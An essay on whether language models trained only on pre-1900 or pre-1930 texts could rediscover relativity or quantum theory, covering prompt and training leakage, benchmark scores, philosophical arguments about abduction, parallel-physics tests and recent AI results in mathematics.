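Hla gave the model four physics problems from the early days of quantum theory and relativity. His prompts described results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain and listed the assumptions that might be wrong. A modern language model graded the answers. Some answers were partly right, including suggestions that light comes in definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla doubts the model was reasoning.

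The prompt's list of suspect assumptions gives the model much of the information it needs to find the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist in 1900 took a thousand things for granted and one of them was wrong. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information. If the prompt lists five suspects, including the wrong one, only about 2.3 bits remain, so the prompt has supplied more than three-quarters of the information. The Cornell researchers gave their program the same kind of help when they told it what sort of law to look for.

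A prompt can also give a model data missing from its training texts. Philipp Lenard found in 1902 that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but does not make them faster, and Einstein relied on this result when he proposed light quanta in 1905. A model trained only on texts from before 1900 would not have seen it. If the prompt includes it, a good answer shows what someone could have concluded in 1902, so the model's possible lead over Einstein shrinks from five years to three.

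Hla then trained some versions further on physics problems. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one of them, this version was trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answer that earn a reward. The problems concerned the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot objects and radioactive decay. If a modern model scores the answers, the rewards can convey modern physics without stating it. For example, rewarding answers that come close to the idea of light quanta can lead a model to that idea fairly quickly, even if its training texts never mention it.

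Hla kept the version from step 385, where its test score peaked, a method of selection that favours lucky scores. The description gives the score as 0.58 but omits the maximum, and it recommends a later version as better. The model can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly three pages, and cannot look back through the literature as it works, as a historian or physicist would.

### How much physics these models know

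Other groups have since built larger models of the same kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English texts from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training texts end in 1913, and compares several models on school science questions. Most of these questions offer four answers, so guessing gets about 25% right.

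| Model | Texts up to | Parameters (billions) | Tokens of text (billions) | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 22 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 54 | 43% | 28% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 260 | 56% | 36% |

The scores are for the base models, before any training in conversation or physics. GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the hard questions. Qwen3-4B, a modern model only slightly larger than GPT-1900, answered 77% of the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones correctly. If a model cannot answer school-level questions about heat or light, its failure to invent relativity is almost no help in judging whether the evidence for relativity was sufficient.

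Some of the knowledge gap between talkie and a modern model comes from questions that mention things unknown in 1930, when talkie's training texts end. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computing. When they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap between the two models roughly halved.

Bad transcription also makes these models much worse. Old texts have to be scanned from paper, and older software for converting the scans to text garbles many pages. A model trained on such transcripts reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcripts of the same pages with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning of the transcripts raised this to 70%.

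The training texts also contain little science. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus is digitised books from Harvard's library. Its only collection of scientific papers, from the Royal Society, makes up 0.13% of the corpus (70 million tokens). The library books include some science, but most of the articles in which physicists reported measurements are missing. Both TypewriterLM and talkie learned mainly from English, while Riemann, Eötvös, Einstein and Minkowski published in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita in French. For general relativity, an English-only model would have to rely on second-hand accounts that had reached English by the cut-off.

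Even when no later text slips into the training data, a model's knowledge thins out before its cut-off date, because books take time to cover recent events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840. The researchers measured how poorly it predicted later histories that narrate events year by year. Its predictions worsened gradually, starting with events before 1840. The court chronicles that make up much of its material for the period end in 1820, because officials compiled those of the next reign only in 1856. Physics probably has a similar lag. A model with a cut-off of 1911 would have been trained on much more text about the ether than about special relativity, which was then only six years old.

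The talkie team ran one test of whether their model could learn something truly new. Nobody in 1930 had seen a computer program, so they showed talkie and other old-text models a few examples in the programming language Python and asked them to write more. Each model got 100 attempts at every problem, with different examples each time, and passed if at least one attempt worked. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would still pass 63% of the time. Even so, the models solved only a small share of the problems, and every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the function that shifts it back, which meant changing a plus to a minus. The results improve slowly as the models get bigger.

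The amount of surviving old text limits how much larger these models can get. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which ran the original ChatGPT in 2022. That model made mistakes in school physics even though its training data included modern textbooks. Currently, no model has both little enough exposure to later physics and strong enough reasoning for the test that Hassabis proposed, so we can learn almost nothing from a failure.

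### Later knowledge that gets in

A success is hard to interpret too, because of leakage. Later knowledge can enter at several points:

- A library may have recorded the wrong date for a modern document, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one.
- Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and sometimes web addresses.
- Newer transcription software, which uses AI, makes fewer errors but sometimes writes modern facts into the text.
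- Developers use modern models to teach the old-text model how to hold a conversation.

Levine and colleagues built a filter to find documents containing anachronisms, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The current version knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The researchers also used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers during training, and the smaller version answered in bulleted lists afterward.

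Luo and colleagues took more care when training their model to converse. They required every answer in their 287,860 pairs of instructions and answers to use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This rule keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but Claude wrote the first thousand instructions, which people then checked for knowledge from later periods.

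To see whether a cut-off works, researchers measure how unexpected a model finds later events. If the model gives a description the probability P, its surprise is

bits per byte = −log₂ P / (length of the description in bytes)

Luo and colleagues measured models' surprise, in bits per byte, at 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Surprise rose after the cut-off dates of models trained on old texts, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly level. This shows that the filtering works on the whole, but the test could not detect one leaked sentence about relativity, which might be enough for a model to pass a rediscovery test. If a leak lowered the surprise of a single event by half a bit per byte, the average over all 2,344 events would fall by only 0.0002.

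Telling a strong modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 would be much easier than training a model only on older texts, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only through cause and effect. A model told to pretend it is early 1929 might advise against buying shares without mentioning the stock market crash. Similarly, a model told to pretend it is 1911 might treat Mercury's orbit as the most important clue without mentioning curved spacetime.

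### Whether a language model could make the leap

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models would fail even in a perfect test. He starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Suppose a dog barks at strangers:

- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. A stranger is at the door, so the dog will bark.
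- Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. The dog has barked at every stranger so far, so it barks at strangers.
- Abduction goes from a surprising result to an explanation. The dog is barking, so there is probably a stranger at the door.

Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. An inductive system, which learns by reducing its errors, would have found almost none in Newton's law. Deduction only works out what a set of assumptions implies, and physicists lacked the right assumptions. Einstein got them by imagining how it would feel to fall from a roof or to stand in an accelerating lift. Language models have no bodily experience to draw on, so Zahavy thinks their structure prevents them from finding new assumptions this way. He thinks systems that can simulate a physical world and act in it might be able to.

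According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy claims only that language models can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He accepts that they can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms.

Zahavy also concedes that a modern language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity, and could in principle have caught the mistake that made Einstein and Grossmann reject nearly the right equations. So even if a model could not have come up with those assumptions itself, as Zahavy argues, it might have prevented the two-and-a-half-year delay that the mistake caused.

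His argument about errors is weaker than it looks. A system that weighed each error against the precision of the measurement would have noticed the small discrepancy of 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit. Like the astronomers, it would then have had several explanations that fit, and more bodily experience would not obviously have helped it choose between them.

Some people came close to relativity without a thought experiment like Einstein's about a man falling off a roof. Voigt, for example, got close to special relativity through algebra alone. Zahavy's evidence that language models are limited also includes 2024 studies in which they struggled to learn arithmetic, but that evidence looks dated given their results in mathematics in 2026.

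Zahavy adds that strong convictions about how the world must be can guide a search when data are scarce, and gives Kepler's belief in the centrality of the Sun as an example. The essayist Ian Leslie also cites Faraday, whose Christian faith led him to expect a unity behind separate forces, and Einstein, who was convinced that the universe is a whole. All three turned out to be right about something important, but Kelvin was just as attached to his theory that atoms were whirlpools, which was wrong.

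Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that something is missing but doubt that it is creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new frameworks, and find AI examples of only the first two. In their view, new ideas are easy to produce when the space to search is large, and the hard part is judging which idea is worth years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes language models towards what most experts would say, while a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first.

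Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, an article about a hobby model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, quotes the psychologist Adam Mastroianni's guess about a super-smart AI in ancient Greece. He thinks that if people asked it how to land on the Moon, it would answer that the Moon is a god. But the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras taught that the Moon was made of earth. A model trained on all the Greek texts would have both views, and it would need some way to tell that the unpopular one was better.

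Shalyt and colleagues think that testing is worthwhile whatever the results. They suggest that if AI systems can rediscover old theories, or find the simple laws of an artificial world, but produce nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories are too complicated or impossible to test. That would support the missing-data reading for today's physics, whatever the obstacle was in 1911.

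### Orbits without gravity and worlds without Newton

A system can predict well without having found the law behind its predictions. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and three colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' next positions well. When they used it to estimate the forces on the planets, its estimates did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best described those estimates changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

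The network may not have needed a force law, since a planet's path is close to an ellipse and a few earlier points are enough to continue an ellipse. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The result suggests that a system trained on astronomical tables up to 1859 could have predicted Mercury's position very well without any theory of why it moved.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, avoids leakage in another way. The tested models have read all of modern physics, but the worlds they have to explain obey different laws, so remembering the textbook doesn't help. Zhang used three worlds:

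| World | Rule | Full passes |
|---|---|---|
| Force gives speed | A push sets how fast a thing moves, and it stops when the push ends | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | Each thing moves towards its natural place | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 15 |

The model received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, with no rule stated. It had to find rules that explained them all, state the rules so that someone else could apply them, predict new cases, and finally review its own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session, and only the written answer carried over to the next. Zhang fixed the questions and marking rules before collecting any results. Two language models marked every answer, with a human check if they disagreed too often.

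Three models each took the test five times in each world. In the world where force gives speed, Claude Opus 4.7 passed three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro once. Gemini usually failed at the start, by interpreting observations as following Newton's law when they contradicted it. GPT-5.5 stated the right rules and made the right predictions all five times, but failed three times because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Ignoring how the rules were organised, 9 of the 15 attempts succeeded. With only five attempts per model, the difference between Claude and Gemini could easily be luck.

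In Decay World, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics partway through. For example, suppose an orbit's size and period both shrink by 1% a second. After ten seconds, both are at 90.4% of their starting values. A model that calculated the size correctly but then used Kepler's law, which relates size to period in our universe, would wrongly put the period at 86%.

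None of the 15 attempts passed, but a model that passed 18% of the time would also fail 15 in a row about one time in twenty. The marking was also strict, since a single wrong prediction failed the whole attempt. In the first two worlds, using a banned word like "friction" also failed the attempt, even if the model used it to say there was no friction.

The reviews give more reason to doubt that a machine would notice what people missed. In every world, the models reported no mistake in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one. A model that could not find its own mistakes might have stayed stuck with something like Einstein's draft theory of 1913.

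These worlds were still much easier than real science because all of the observations were relevant and a simple rule explained them. Nobody had to work out which facts mattered, as Mojica did when he chose to study the CRISPR repeats rather than the many other unexplained sequences in bacteria.

### Mathematics, where measurements cannot be missing

Everything mathematicians need to settle a conjecture follows from axioms already in print, so any delay must come from missing ideas, missing tools or too little calculation, rather than missing measurements. Language models have also done much better in mathematics than in physics.

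A row of 100 dots spaced 1 centimetre apart has 99 pairs at exactly that distance, and a ten-by-ten grid with the same spacing has 180. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, for very large numbers of dots on a flat page, no arrangement has many more such pairs than a carefully scaled grid. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had found arrangements with many more. Nine outside mathematicians helped to verify the result, according to Zhang.

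The conjecture stood for 80 years, but a better reasoner might not have been able to resolve it that much sooner. Shalyt and colleagues explain that the model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. A reasoner that needed both would have had to wait for the later technique or invent it.

Anthropic's model Fable also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. It said that if such formulas change volumes by the same factor everywhere, two different lists never give the same result. A proposed counterexample is fairly easy to check by working out the factor with algebra and confirming that two different lists give the same result. Fable's construction was hard to understand at first, but people later explained it geometrically and generalised it. The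 delay may reflect the amount of searching needed as much as a missing idea.

IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which rules out errors in the logic. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what Erdős meant and that nobody had already published a solution. OpenAI's 2025 announcement about GPT-5 went wrong on the second point.

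Larger claims are harder to assess. In September 2026 OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing liquids. In October it published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

These results are the best evidence so far that a machine can find what people overlooked without new observations. They don't show that such finds are common, since Gemini settled fewer than 2% of the Erdős problems that Google's researchers reviewed early in 2026. Each problem also had a precise statement and a clear test of success. Giorgos Evangelopoulos, a writer quoted by NewsNowGR, says AI has become good at finding answers once someone else has set up the search and shown it where to look.

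Physics has no checker like Lean. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, it describes gravity in empty space, gives finite answers where such calculations normally produce infinities, and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the preprint a publicity stunt. A few days earlier, a physicist had argued in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026) that even a better candidate theory from a machine would have to be tested against measurements that nobody has taken.
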